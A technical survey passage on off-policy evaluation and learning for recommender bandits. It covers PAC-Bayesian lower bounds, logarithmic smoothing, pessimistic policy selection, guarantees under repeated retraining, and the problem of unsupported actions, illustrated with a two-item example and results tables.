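Sakhi and colleagues (2023) use the bound itself as the learning objective, choosing the policy with the highest lower bound on its value. They define a policy's *guaranteed improvement* as this lower bound minus the value of π_0, which the average reward in the log estimates quite precisely. If the chosen policy's guaranteed improvement is positive, engineers deploy it. Otherwise, they keep π_0 running and collect more data. The method has no penalty to tune and needs no held-out records.

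It does need a tighter bound, and they derived two. The first keeps the floor τ and applies Olivier Catoni's sharper inequality. They prove that this bound is never looser than a slightly improved version of London and Sandler's. For the policy that always shows B in the two-item service, it guarantees 0.33 with 1,000 records and 0.56 with 100,000.

The second bound allows a baseline correction, which shifts every reward by a constant. With rewards between 0 and 1, a baseline of 0.5 halves the largest possible absolute reward, which quarters the bound's variance term. But some of the shifted rewards are negative, so clipping can now raise an estimate as well as lower it. The bound subtracts an allowance for this, and calculating it requires the logging policy's probability for every possible action in each logged context.

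Sakhi and colleagues compared the bounds on two image datasets and two multi-label datasets, with logging policies that ranged from nearly uniform to sharply peaked. The older bound failed to guarantee an improvement in any setting. The Catoni-type bound guaranteed one in most settings and did best when the logging policy was close to uniform, but it sometimes failed on the image datasets when the logging policy was peaked. The second bound, with a baseline of 0.5, guaranteed an improvement in every setting. The bounds that gave the best guarantees also produced the policies with the best true values.

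These bounds still contain the floor τ and loosen as τ approaches zero. Aouali's thesis gives a bound for the estimator that divides by the propensity raised to a power α. The bound remains usable at α = 1, which is plain unclipped IPS, provided a variance-like term stays finite. On four image datasets it generally led to better policies than the earlier bounds, except when the logging policy was uniform. An α of about 0.7 worked best with weak or average logging policies, and α could be close to 1 with good ones. Aouali notes as a weakness that the bound limits overestimates and underestimates equally, although a deployment guarantee needs to protect only against overestimates. Errors in weighted rewards are also skewed, because one rare success can push an average far too high but nothing can push it equally far too low.

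### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, derived a one-sided bound with no floor. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π that comes from a distribution Q over decision rules satisfies

V(π) ≥ (1/n) Σ_i (π(a_i | x_i) / λ) ln(1 + λ r_i / π_0(a_i | x_i)) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (λn)

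The analyst fixes λ > 0 before seeing the log. The first term is the *smoothed estimate* and the second is the *slack*. As λ approaches zero, the smoothed estimate becomes plain IPS, but the slack grows without limit. A larger λ reduces the slack but shrinks the large weights more. A common compromise is λ = 1/√n. The full result is V(π) ≥ (e^(λL) − 1)/λ, where L is the right-hand side, but it is only slightly stronger at these settings.

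With n = 1,000, λ is 0.032. A successful action that the new policy would certainly choose has a raw weight of 10 and a smoothed weight of 8.7 if π_0 chose it with probability 0.1. If π_0 chose it with probability 0.001, the raw weight is 1,000 and the smoothed weight is 110. Hard clipping at 1/λ would cut the raw weight to 32, the same as for every other rare action, whereas the smoothed weight keeps rising as the propensity falls.

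If the learned policy has a KL divergence of 5 and δ is 0.05, the slack with 1,000 records is (5 + 3.0)/31.6, or 0.25. With 100,000 records and λ again equal to 1/√n, the slack falls to 0.025. The smoothing also weakens as the log grows, unlike a fixed floor or cap, so a raw weight of 10 counts as 9.8 at 100,000 records.

Sakhi and colleagues found the logarithm by looking for the estimator with the best guarantee. They derived a family of bounds for every estimator that never counts a reward for more than plain IPS does. When the bound uses only the average and the average square of the weighted rewards, the best choice is to cap each weighted reward at 1/λ, which is ordinary clipping if rewards are 0 or 1. If the bound also uses all higher powers, it is best to leave the weights unchanged, and the logarithm comes from the bound itself. The formula above is a variant for learning, which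 smooths the propensity instead of the whole weight so that the estimate stays an average over rules.

### Why the bound holds

The proof starts with a single decision rule h. For each record, let X_i(h) be r_i / π_0(a_i | x_i) if h would have picked the logged action, and 0 otherwise. By the argument for IPS, the expected value of X_i(h) is the rule's true value, V(h), so the ratio (1 + λX_i(h)) / (1 + λV(h)) has expected value 1. Since the records are independent, the product of this ratio over all n records also has expected value 1.

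If the reference distribution P does not depend on the log, averaging the product over rules drawn from P gives a quantity whose expected value over logs is still 1. This quantity is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ in at most a fraction δ of logs.

The last step moves from P to the learned distribution Q. For any positive quantity, the average of its logarithm under Q is at most the logarithm of its average under P, plus KL(Q‖P). This inequality holds for every Q, including one that the learner chose by studying the log. Applied to the product, it gives

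Σ_i E_Q[ln(1 + λX_i(h))] − n E_Q[ln(1 + λV(h))] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)

where E_Q is the average over rules drawn from Q. A rule either picks the logged action or does not, so the first sum is λn times the smoothed estimate. The second term is at most λn times V(π), because ln(1 + x) never exceeds x. Dividing by λn and rearranging gives the bound.

### Choosing the policy with the best guarantee

*Pessimism* is the learning rule that picks the policy with the highest guaranteed value instead of the one with the highest estimated value. In the two-item service, the policy that maximises the logarithmic smoothing bound shows each item with probability proportional to its old probability times e^(λnS), where S is the smoothed estimate for always showing that item.

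The reward-weighted rule also multiplies old probabilities, but it raises B's share relative to A's by a factor of 1.2 at each retraining, regardless of the log's size. Under the pessimistic rule, the factor increases with the amount of evidence, from 2.6 with 1,000 records to about 1,700 with 10,000. The table shows the version that follows π_0 when each item succeeds at its usual rate, with λ = 1/√n and δ = 0.05.

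| Records | Share of displays going to B | Guaranteed value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% | 0.40 | 0.522 |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 0.52 | 0.599 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.57 | 0.600 |

With 1,000 records, the best guarantee is below the 0.51 that π_0 earns, so engineers who required a guaranteed improvement would keep π_0, even though the learned policy is slightly better. With 10,000 records, they could switch almost entirely to B with a small guaranteed gain.

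Pessimism also limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. Sakhi and colleagues prove that this limit depends on how well the log covers the best policy, not on how well it covers the others. A bad policy that the log covers poorly does little harm, because the learner is unlikely to give it a high guaranteed value. In the two-item service with 100,000 records, the result puts the chosen policy's value within 0.06 of the value of always showing B.

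Sakhi and colleagues tested three uses of the idea, all on classification data turned into logs. The first was evaluating one fixed policy, which needs no KL term. On the kropt dataset, their guaranteed value fell short of the true value by 36% with 256 records and by 3.5% with 16,384. The variance-based bound for clipped IPS that underlies CRM fell short by 92% and 14%. The closest competing bound, which adds a constant to every propensity, fell short by 37% and 4.1%. Most of the improvement over CRM's bound therefore did not come from the logarithm alone, although they prove that their bound is never looser than this competing bound.

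The second use was choosing among four policies: a faulty logging policy, an ideal one, and two that a learner had trained on the log. Over 110 trials, choosing by the IPS or self-normalised estimate sometimes selected a policy worse than the logging policy, but the pessimistic methods never did. Logarithmic smoothing gave this protection and still found the best policy about as often as self-normalisation.

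The third was learning a policy from scratch, in 200 scenarios on four datasets. On average, the learned policy was guaranteed to close 26% of the gap between the logging policy and a perfect one, and actually closed 37%. The guarantee was clearly better than the guarantees from the earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds. The actual improvement was about the same as with the rival method that adds a constant to the propensities.

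### Removing the choice of λ

The best λ depends on the KL divergence of the learned policy, which nobody knows before seeing the log. Suppose the two-item service has 100 equally common types of listener, and the reference treats the choice for each type as independent. A policy that switches every type to B then has a KL divergence of 100 × 2.3, or 230. With 100,000 records and λ = 1/√n, the slack is 0.74 and the guarantee is worthless. With a λ nine times larger, the guarantee would be about 0.45. The divergence would be only 2.3 if the reference used a single random draw to set the choice for all types, so the bound depends heavily on how the reference links choices across contexts.

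Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits*, remove λ from the bound. They divide the possible KL values into bands one unit wide, use the best λ for each band and spread the failure probability across the bands. For the plain IPS estimate, this gives

|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ (1/ε) √((KL(π‖μ) + ln(4.19/δ)) / n)

where μ is a reference policy fixed in advance and ε is the lowest probability that the logging policy gives to any action. The bound shrinks with n at the same rate as if the analyst had chosen λ after seeing the data. It also permits several known logging policies in one log. The paper contains no experiments.

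The factor 1/ε makes the bound loose when some actions are rare. The next table compares the guarantees for always showing B in the two-item service, with π_0 as the reference and δ = 0.05.

| Bound | 1,000 records | 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| London and Sandler, 2018 | below 0 | 0.42 |
| Sakhi and colleagues, 2023, Catoni type | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Sakhi and colleagues, 2024, logarithmic smoothing | 0.35 | 0.57 |
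| Gouverneur and colleagues, 2025 | below 0 | 0.52 |

In this example the 2025 bound is looser than the logarithmic smoothing bound, partly because it uses the lowest propensity for every record, while logarithmic smoothing uses each record's own. The 2025 bound is also looser because it covers errors in both directions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

All of these bounds concern the average of the reward that the servers recorded, and they assume that contexts and responses stay as they were when π_0 collected the log. If the reward is listening time, the bounds can guarantee an improvement only in listening time. The 2024 paper lists the assumption of independent records as a limitation, because it does not suit the long-term effects of a system's choices. The guarantee of 0.57 for B would no longer hold if listeners grew tired of B. Sakhi and colleagues also expect their method to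 perform poorly when the number of actions is extremely large, unless engineers add structure that links similar actions.

The guarantee covers only the randomised policy, but many services would prefer to deploy the learned model's top choice in each context. London and Sandler found that this version did better than the randomised one in their tests, but they note that their analysis does not directly support it.

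The KL term also penalizes large departures from the logging policy, whether they are good or bad. Aouali gives an example with 100 actions, whose success rates fall steadily from 10% for action 1 to 0.1% for action 100. The logging policy takes action 50 in 95% of cases and spreads the other 5% evenly. Action 50 succeeds 5.1% of the time. The KL divergence is 7.6 for switching to either action 1, the best, or action 100, the worst. Aouali shows that with 50,000 records, hard clipping leads a learner back to action 50. Logarithmic smoothing with λ = 1/√n does the same. It guarantees a success rate of at least 3.7% for always taking action 50 and nothing for always taking action 1, although action 1 succeeds nearly twice as often. The guarantee for action 1 would overtake the one for action 50 only after about 1.3 million records.

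## Do the guarantees hold when each version collects the data for the next?

The bounds in the previous section assume independent records, and retraining breaks that assumption because each version depends on what its predecessors logged. Almost the same guarantee still holds, so after every retraining the pooled log gives a lower limit on the new version's value. The known proofs that the versions also approach the best policy rely on an assumption about the best action that an operator cannot check.

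### How luck passes from one log to the next

Suppose a service shows item B, which succeeds 60% of the time, to its first listener. The next version shows B to the second listener with probability 0.9 if it succeeded and 0.1 if it failed. Dividing B's successes by its displays then gives 0.50 on average, not 0.60. The estimate is too low because B usually gets a second display after a success, which can pull its rate down, but rarely gets one after a failure, when it could pull the rate up.

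Importance weighting removes this bias. A success on the second display gets a weight of 1/0.9 after a lucky start and 10 after an unlucky one. The second record's expected contribution is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.6 after a lucky start and 0.1 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.6 after an unlucky one.

The same argument works for any number of versions. Given the earlier records, π_j is an ordinary policy with known propensities, so the IPS proof applies to its batch as it would to a single log. Each batch therefore gives an unbiased estimate for any policy fixed beforehand, and so does the pooled log. Zenati, Diemert and colleagues (2023) prove this for pooled logs in *Sequential Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, provided that rewards do not change between batches.

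The argument requires each record's weight to use the propensity of the version that logged it. The *balance heuristic*, a common way to lower the variance of estimates from a pooled log, instead divides by the average propensity across all versions. That average includes later versions, which were trained on the earlier records, so the weights again depend on chance outcomes in those records. In the two-listener example, the balance heuristic's estimate of the value of always showing B averages 0.51. Zenati and colleagues note that the heuristic's known advantages assume independent data.

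### A bound for every retraining

The single-log proof used independence to show that a product of ratios, one per record, has an expected value of 1. With retraining, each ratio still has an expected value of 1 given all earlier batches, so the running product is a *martingale*. This is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game.

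By *Ville's inequality*, a martingale that starts at 1 and is never negative has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For example, a gambler who starts with one coin, makes only fair bets and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 coins, even if he changes his bets after every round. Markov's inequality, which the single-log proof used, gives the same bound only for a single time chosen in advance.

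Haddouche and Sakhi combine this with logarithmic smoothing. Let each version π_0, …, π_(K−1) log m records, so that the pool holds N = Km. P, Q and λ have the same meaning as in the single-log bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every policy and for every number of deployments K at once:

V(π) ≥ (1/N) Σ_j Σ_i (π(a_i | x_i) / λ) ln(1 + λ r_i / π_j(a_i | x_i)) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (λN)

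The outer sum runs over versions and the inner sum over the records that version j logged. With K = 1, this is the single-log bound. Dependence between batches adds no extra term. The bound holds however the next version is chosen, even by an engineer's judgement, as long as the choice uses only past data. Batches can be as small as one record, so the bound applies to services that update continuously and record each version's propensities.

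The guarantees cover all rounds together, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. With separate 95% guarantees for 100 retrainings, about five could be wrong.

However, the same λ must be used in every round. If the analyst picks the λ that suits the final pool, the early guarantees are weak. The analyst can instead fix a different λ for each round in advance and divide δ among the rounds, for example by giving the Kth retraining δ/(K(K+1)). At the hundredth retraining, this adds 9.2 to the ln(1/δ) term.

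### Algorithm 1 in the two-item service

Haddouche and Sakhi turn the bound into a learning procedure, Algorithm 1. The service deploys the current version, adds its m records to the pool, and next deploys the policy with the highest lower bound computed from the whole pool. The reference stays at π_0 because any later version would depend on the data. As the pool grows, the bound favours policies close to π_0 less strongly.

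The next table shows the two-item service over five batches of 1,000 records, with λ = 1/√5,000 and each item succeeding at its usual rate.

| Version | Share of displays going to B | Value |
|---|---|---|
| π_0 | 10% | 0.510 |
| π_1 | 22% | 0.522 |
| π_2 | 48% | 0.548 |
| π_3 | 79% | 0.579 |
| π_4 | 95% | 0.595 |
| π_5 | 99.4% | 0.599 |

If π_0 had logged all 5,000 records, the next version would show B 92% of the time. Its guaranteed value would be 0.49, compared with 0.51 for π_5. Redeployment helps because it raises B's propensity. Every success for B in π_0's log has a raw weight of 10, which smoothing cuts to 9.4. In π_4's log, the raw weight is close to 1 and smoothing hardly changes it. The service also earns more during data collection, an average of 0.551 per display with redeployment compared with 0.51 without it.

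Using a single λ weakens the guarantee in the early rounds. After the first 1,000 records, the guaranteed value is only 0.29, compared with 0.40 when λ is chosen for 1,000 records.

### How fast the versions improve

A lower bound on each version's value does not show that the versions approach the best policy. For Algorithm 1, Haddouche and Sakhi prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V* − V(π_K) ≤ (λ/K) Σ_j S_j + 2 (KL(Q*‖P) + ln(2/δ)) / (λN)

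where V* is the value of the best policy and Q* is the distribution that defines it. S_j is the average square of the weighted rewards that version j's log gives for the best policy. In the two-item service it equals 0.6 divided by version j's probability of showing B, so it is 6 for π_0 and 0.63 for π_4. Over the five versions it averages 2.3, compared with 6 if π_0 logs everything. If S_j stays bounded and λ = 1/√N, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the same rate as for a single log.

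S_j never reaches zero, though. Even if every version always showed B, every weight would be 1 and S_j would equal the average squared reward, which is 0.6. Algorithm 2 replaces S_j with a quantity that can shrink to zero, by estimating how much a policy *gains* over the versions that collected the data. Without smoothing, each record would contribute (w_i − 1) r_i, the weighted reward minus the reward the service actually received. With smoothing, the contribution is

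(π(a_i | x_i) / λ) ln(1 + λ r_i / (π_j(a_i | x_i)(1 − λ r_i))) + (1/λ) ln(1 − λ r_i)

for some λ between 0 and 1. The average of these terms, minus the same slack as before, is a lower bound on π's value minus the average value of the versions so far. The last term does not depend on π, so the learner can leave it out when it searches for the best policy.

If π resembles the version that logged a record, the importance weight w_i is near 1 and the record's contribution is near zero, whatever the reward. The quantity that replaces S_j is 5.3 for π_0, not much below 6, but 0.03 for π_4. It approaches zero as the versions approach the best policy, so better versions produce more informative logs.

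This feedback gives a faster rate. Haddouche and Sakhi prove that for any α from 0 up to but not including 1, and with a suitable λ, Algorithm 2 satisfies

V* − V(π_K) ≤ C_α / (√m K^α)

When α is above 1/2, adding deployments reduces the bound faster than enlarging the batches does. A more general version allows batches of varying size, but its bound no longer improves with batch size because some batches might hold only one record.

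The constant is large. It equals 64γ (KL(Q*‖P) + ln(2/δ)) / (1 − α), where γ is 3 divided by the product of three quantities: the gap in average reward between the best and second-best actions, the share of contexts with at least that gap, and the lowest probability that any version gives the best action. In the two-item service, γ is 3 / (0.1 × 1 × 0.1), or 300. Before any training, π_0 has a shortfall of 0.09. With 1,000 records per batch, the theorem guarantees a smaller shortfall only after more than a million retrainings. The theorem describes how progress scales, but an operator could not use it to decide when to stop.

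### A minimum probability for the best action

Both convergence rates assume that every policy the learner may deploy gives the best action in every context at least some fixed probability C* > 0. This condition is weaker than the one in earlier work, which required a minimum probability for every action. Without it, S_j has no upper limit, and a single version that gives the best action almost no probability can make the bound useless.

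An operator cannot check the condition without knowing the best action, which is what the service is trying to find. In the two-item service, A sometimes looks better by chance in π_0's first 1,000 records, and an operator relying on those records would check the probability of A instead of the better item. The condition also applies to every context, including those that have never appeared in the log.

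Haddouche and Sakhi think the condition is plausible because the first version should cover the good actions and later versions should move closer to the best policy. But the claim about later versions assumes the convergence that the theorem is meant to establish. They leave open whether the cautious update could make the condition unnecessary.

The operator can enforce the condition by giving every action a minimum probability, but with a million items that minimum cannot exceed one in a million, and γ grows in inverse proportion to it. The lower bound on value does not need the condition, because the absence of rewards for items that a version never showed can only lower the bound.

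### More deployments with the same amount of data

Haddouche and Sakhi tested whether splitting a fixed amount of data across more deployments produces a better final policy. They simulated logs from image datasets, with images as contexts and labels as actions. A correct label earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and a wrong label with probability 0.2. MNIST has 10 labels for handwritten digits, and CIFAR100 has 100 labels. Each run used 57,000 interactions.

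| Deployments | MNIST, Algorithm 1 | MNIST, Algorithm 2 | CIFAR100, Algorithm 1 | CIFAR100, Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.766 | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

On MNIST, using more than ten deployments brought no further gain. On CIFAR100, the score was still rising between 10 and 100 deployments, and Algorithm 2's advantage was larger.

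These scores appear to be the share of correct labels, not the average reward, because a uniform policy over 100 labels scores 0.010 in the same experiments but would earn an average reward of 0.206. Converted to average reward, Algorithm 1's gain on CIFAR100 is from about 0.32 to 0.50.

The results depend heavily on the starting policy. The main text describes this policy as uniform, but the appendix sets it to 0.2 on a scale where 0 is uniform and 1 is a policy trained on 5% of the labelled data. The appendix also reports CIFAR100 results for other starting policies, shown here for Algorithm 1.

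| Setting of the starting policy | Starting score | 1 deployment | 10 deployments | 100 deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.268 | 0.430 | 0.527 | 0.583 |
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.630 |

A policy that started by choosing uniformly at random was still wrong more than 95% of the time after 100 deployments. Algorithm 2 did somewhat better, with an accuracy of 0.077. Redeployment helped most when the first version was better than chance but far from good.

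The experiment changed λ as well as the number of deployments. Haddouche and Sakhi set λ to 1/√m, so going from 1 deployment to 100 made λ ten times larger and the final pull towards π_0 ten times weaker. Some of the improvement may come from that weaker pull rather than better data. The rewards were simulated and never changed, so the results do not show how the algorithms would perform with users who respond to what they have seen.

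### Three other ways to handle dependent records

Zenati and colleagues avoid most of the dependence by training each version only on its predecessor's batch. Given the logging policy, the records within a batch are independent, so ordinary bounds apply. Each batch is twice as large as the last, so the newest always holds about half of all records, which limits the loss from discarding the rest. The learner maximises an IPS-type estimate minus a CRM penalty.

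The guarantees need two assumptions. First, the ratio between any two policies' probabilities for the same action must stay below a fixed limit. Haddouche and Sakhi equate this with a minimum probability for every action when the set of actions is finite. Second, the variance of the best policy's weights in data logged by another policy must shrink at least as fast as some power β of the logging policy's shortfall. After n records, the final shortfall is of order (log n)/n if β is 1 and (log n)/√n if β is 0, which is no better than CRM on a single log.

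In the two-item service, the variance is 1/p − 1 for a policy that shows B with probability p, and the shortfall is 0.1 × (1 − p). The condition holds with β = 1 as long as p stays above some fixed positive value. As p approaches zero, the variance grows without limit while the shortfall never exceeds 0.1, so the condition fails for every β. The condition therefore requires that no version nearly stop showing the best item.

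Zenati and colleagues compared sequential CRM with repeated logging by π_0, using equal amounts of data. In a simulated task where the action is a number, such as a price, the sequential method reached 80% of the best achievable reward with 51,200 records, while single-policy logging needed 6.6 million. The sequential method also did better on all five of their benchmark tasks. On the Yeast labelling data, for example, it cut the error from 0.362 to 0.294. For these benchmarks, they chose the best setting of each method by its test results. In the labelling tasks, they also pooled all past batches, which their theory does not cover. They found pooling effective but left guarantees for it to future work.

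Haddouche and Sakhi later ran the original version, without pooling, on four image datasets. With ten deployments, it performed worse than both of their algorithms, although it narrowed the gap to Algorithm 1 on CIFAR100. The doubling schedule hurt it early on because its first batches were small. On MNIST, its first batch held 56 records, compared with 5,700 for the other algorithms.

Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data*, study a learner that trains once on the whole log of a system that kept changing. They do not analyse the effects of deploying the result. They assume that the weights at each step have a known cap, which may grow as the system explores less. If the system explores at step t with probability t^(−ρ), the learned policy's shortfall after T steps is of order T^(−(1−ρ)/2). This rate matches a known lower limit for any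 learning method. An earlier analysis had proved only T^(−(1/2−ρ)). With ρ = 1/3 and a million records, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

Bibaut and colleagues ran an adaptive system on 51 datasets. At step t, the system chose an action at random with probability t^(−1/3) and otherwise took the action it predicted to be best. They then trained reward models on its log of 100,000 records and tested the predictions on uniformly random actions. Importance weighting clearly improved linear models, which were too simple for the data, but made about no difference for decision trees, which fit better. The correction therefore matters most when the model cannot represent the true rewards, so that fitting some cases more accurately means fitting others less accurately.

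*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that updates the policy after every record and keeps all past data. The learner uses clipped weights and a variance penalty, and like Algorithm 2 it subtracts the reward the service received. Its *regret* is the total reward lost compared with deploying the best available policy from the start. Under the same variance condition as Zenati and colleagues with β = 1, and for policies with a fixed number of parameters, regret after T records is of order log² T. For smaller β, regret grows at the same rate as in sequential CRM, up to logarithmic factors, and the learner achieves this without doubling batches or discarding records.

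When β = 1, the cap on the weights rises slowly, reaching only about 16 after a million records. This is enough because the bias from clipping is at most proportional to the variance of the weights, and that variance shrinks as the versions improve.

Girard and colleagues do not require a minimum probability for every action. But they measure the size of the policy class on a logarithmic scale, where a probability of zero is infinitely far away, and say that in practice one works with policies whose probabilities stay away from zero. "Best available" then means the best of those policies. If a service must show each of two items at least 5% of the time, its regret is measured against 0.595 rather than 0.60. Their learner must also solve a difficult optimisation problem after every record, and they leave open whether faster approximations would keep the guarantee.

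| Method | Training data | What limits the weights | Best-case shortfall after n records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential CRM | Latest batch only | Bounded ratio between any two policies | (log n)/n |
| One-time training on an adaptive log | Whole log, once | Known cap at each step, which may grow | n^(−(1−ρ)/2), or faster if the best action stands out |
| Updating after every record | Whole log | Variance condition and a growing cap | (log² n)/n, averaged over the run |
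| Algorithm 1 | Whole log | Minimum probability for the best action | 1/√n |
| Algorithm 2 | Whole log, in batches of m | The same minimum, plus a gap between actions | 1/(√m K^α), with α below 1 |

### Why an unbiased estimate can have a bad confidence interval

The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the error follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, which large independent samples produce. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) warn in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* that common estimates from adaptive data can be biased or have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are more frequent than under a normal distribution. Bibaut and colleagues state that IPS and doubly robust estimates stay unbiased but may no longer be approximately normal, even in large samples.

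Suppose an unlucky first log leads the next version to show B once in 1,000 displays, and that version logs 1,000 records. Its log has a 55% chance of containing no success for B. The IPS estimate and its calculated standard error are then both zero, so the interval contains only zero, which is wrong. In the other 45% of cases, each success counts 1,000 times and the estimate is at least 1. The estimate still averages 0.6 over all possible logs.

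Larger logs do not always solve the problem. Suppose items A and B both succeed 50% of the time, the first version shows them equally often, and the second gives 90% of displays to whichever item has the higher estimate. Chance decides which item that is, however long the first log. If it is A, the second batch's estimate for B has a standard error about four times larger than if it is B. The error in B's pooled estimate therefore follows a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one, and chance in the first log determines which one applies.

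Hadad and colleagues restore normality by reweighting the records in a doubly robust estimate so that no part of the log contributes too much variance. In the example with equal items, a doubly robust estimate with a reward model that predicts 0.5 has a per-record variance of 0.25 divided by B's propensity. Multiplying each record's term by the square root of that propensity brings the variance to 0.25 in every batch, whichever item got ahead. Bibaut and colleagues say this method works only if the data come from policies that ignore context, and that a later extension covers policies that use it. For training rather than measuring uncertainty, they found that square-root weights did worse than full importance weights with linear models.

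The bound from Ville's inequality does not depend on normality, so it remains valid in all these cases. The standard interval is not guaranteed to be valid when applied to a pooled retraining log.

### When the mix of contexts changes

The bound for Algorithm 1 and all the convergence results assume that the mix of contexts is the same for every version. Haddouche and Sakhi also prove a bound that holds however the mix changes from one batch to the next. In that setting, the learner trains only on the latest batch, because older records may describe contexts that no longer occur, and uses the previous version as the reference for each new one. The bound's slack depends on the average KL divergence between successive versions, so it stays large if the versions keep changing.

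This bound applies to the average value of the new versions, where each version's value is calculated on the contexts in the batch that trained it. A version trained on December's listeners gets a guarantee for December, although the service will deploy it in January. Even this more general bound assumes that an action's average reward in a given context stays the same. Haddouche and Sakhi leave open whether their algorithms still converge when contexts shift.

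## What happens when later versions stop trying some actions?

As retraining succeeds, each version less often shows the items it rates lower, so its log contains less data that could correct those ratings. Importance weighting can correct for a low propensity if the log is long enough, but not for a propensity of zero. Unless something ensures that low-rated items are still shown sometimes, a mistaken rating can become permanent.

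### How success uses up the evidence

In the two-item service, B's true advantage over A is 0.10. The table shows how many interactions a log needs before this advantage equals two standard errors of the estimated difference.

| Share of displays going to B | Interactions needed, IPS | Interactions needed, self-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,600 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 24,000 | 9,700 |
| 0.1% | 240,000 | 96,000 |

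Self-normalisation cuts the requirement by more than half, but with either estimator the number grows about tenfold each time B's share falls tenfold.

Once the service favors B, the better item, it collects too little data on A. Under Haddouche and Sakhi's Algorithm 1, A gets 0.6% of displays after the fifth retraining, and separating the two items using only that version's log would take about 34,000 interactions. This hardly matters when B really is better, but A sometimes looks better in an early log by chance. If the learner responds by cutting B to 0.1% of displays, detecting the mistake takes another 240,000 interactions, and if it stops showing B altogether, the mistake is never detected.

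### What IPS leaves out

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study logs in which overlap fails. They call an action *unsupported* in a context if the logging policy gives it zero probability there. In a recommender with a large catalogue, they note, only a small percentage of items may have support. The bias of the IPS estimate for a policy π is

bias = −E_x [ Σ_(a unsupported in x) π(a | x) r(x, a) ]

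where E_x is the average over contexts. IPS therefore counts every unsupported action as if it earned nothing. If π_0 shows only A, the estimate for always showing B is 0 instead of 0.6, and the estimate for an even split is 0.25 instead of 0.55.

The *support divergence* between π and π_0 is the average probability that π takes an unsupported action. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, for any set of policies that includes π_0, under some pattern of rewards an IPS learner can fall short of the best policy by at least the largest support divergence in the set, even with unlimited data. This can happen when every supported action earns 0 and every unsupported action earns 1. The IPS estimate is then 0 for every policy, so the learner may keep π_0, which earns 0, when a policy with a support divergence of 0.6 would earn 0.6.

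Their illustration uses rewards from −1 to 0, which reverses the direction of the error. A good policy has a value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy puts 60% of its probability on unsupported actions that each earn −1, IPS omits their −0.6 contribution and estimates the policy's value at −0.1, the same as the good policy's. Training therefore shifts probability toward unsupported actions when rewards are negative and away from them when rewards are positive. Propensity overfitting also depends on the sign of the rewards, but it comes from chance in a finite log, whereas this error would remain even with unlimited data.

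Clipping does not help, because it changes the weights on records and the log has no records of an unsupported action. Clipping is also meant to reduce variance, but the error here is bias. Self-normalisation replaces one assumption with another. For the even split, it gives an estimate of 0.5, which is right only if B succeeds exactly as often as A.

### Barring unsupported actions

The most direct remedy is to forbid the new policy from taking unsupported actions. The engineer sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. IPS is then unbiased for every policy that remains, but none of them can choose an unsupported action, even a good one.

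Repeated retraining makes this restriction stricter. Let S_k(x) be the set of actions that π_k might take in context x. If engineers train π_(k+1) only on π_k's log and bar whatever that log does not support, S_(k+1)(x) must lie inside S_k(x). The same holds at the next retraining, so

S_0(x) ⊇ S_1(x) ⊇ S_2(x) ⊇ …

The set of available actions can shrink but never grow, so an action that one version drops, even by accident, is missing from every later version.

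Pooling in older logs relaxes the rule only partly. It lets π_(k+1) take any action that some earlier version could have taken. But π_1 can only take actions in S_0(x), so the same is true of π_2 and every version after it. A later version can bring back an item that π_0 showed and π_1 dropped, but it cannot introduce one that π_0 never showed.

Bringing an item back also depends on how the estimator uses the pooled logs. Suppose π_0 logs 1,000 records with B at 10%, and the next three versions each log 1,000 records with A alone. If each record's weight uses the propensity of the version that logged it, the last three batches add only zeros to the average for B, and its estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.15. The balance heuristic avoids this by using B's average propensity across the pool, which is 0.025. Each of B's 60 successes then gets a weight of 40, and the estimate is 0.6 again. The engineer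 could also leave out the batches that never showed B. Either way, the estimate still relies on 100 displays of B, so its standard error stays near 0.05 however many batches without B follow.

Barring actions also takes more computation, because the system has to calculate the actions' probabilities under the logging policy for every request it serves to know which ones to bar. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that after several rounds of retraining, this means running the whole sequence of old policies for each request.

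### Predicting the missing rewards

Another remedy fills the gap with a reward model r̂:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ_i [ w_i r_i + Σ_(a unsupported in x_i) π(a | x_i) r̂(x_i, a) ]

The bias is now the reward model's average error on unsupported actions, weighted by how often π takes them. Doubly robust estimation also relies on the model's predictions for these actions, because there are no logged rewards to correct them. The cautious option is to set r̂ to the lowest possible reward for these actions. If rewards range from 0 to 1, that value is 0, which gives plain IPS again.

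Over several retrainings, a reward model's overestimate of an untried action can be corrected, while an underestimate can persist. Suppose π_0 shows only A, and the reward model predicts that B would succeed 80% of the time. The next version shows B, which succeeds 60% of the time, and retraining on that log corrects the prediction. If the model instead predicts 45%, the next version keeps showing A, so later logs contain no data on B that could correct the estimate.

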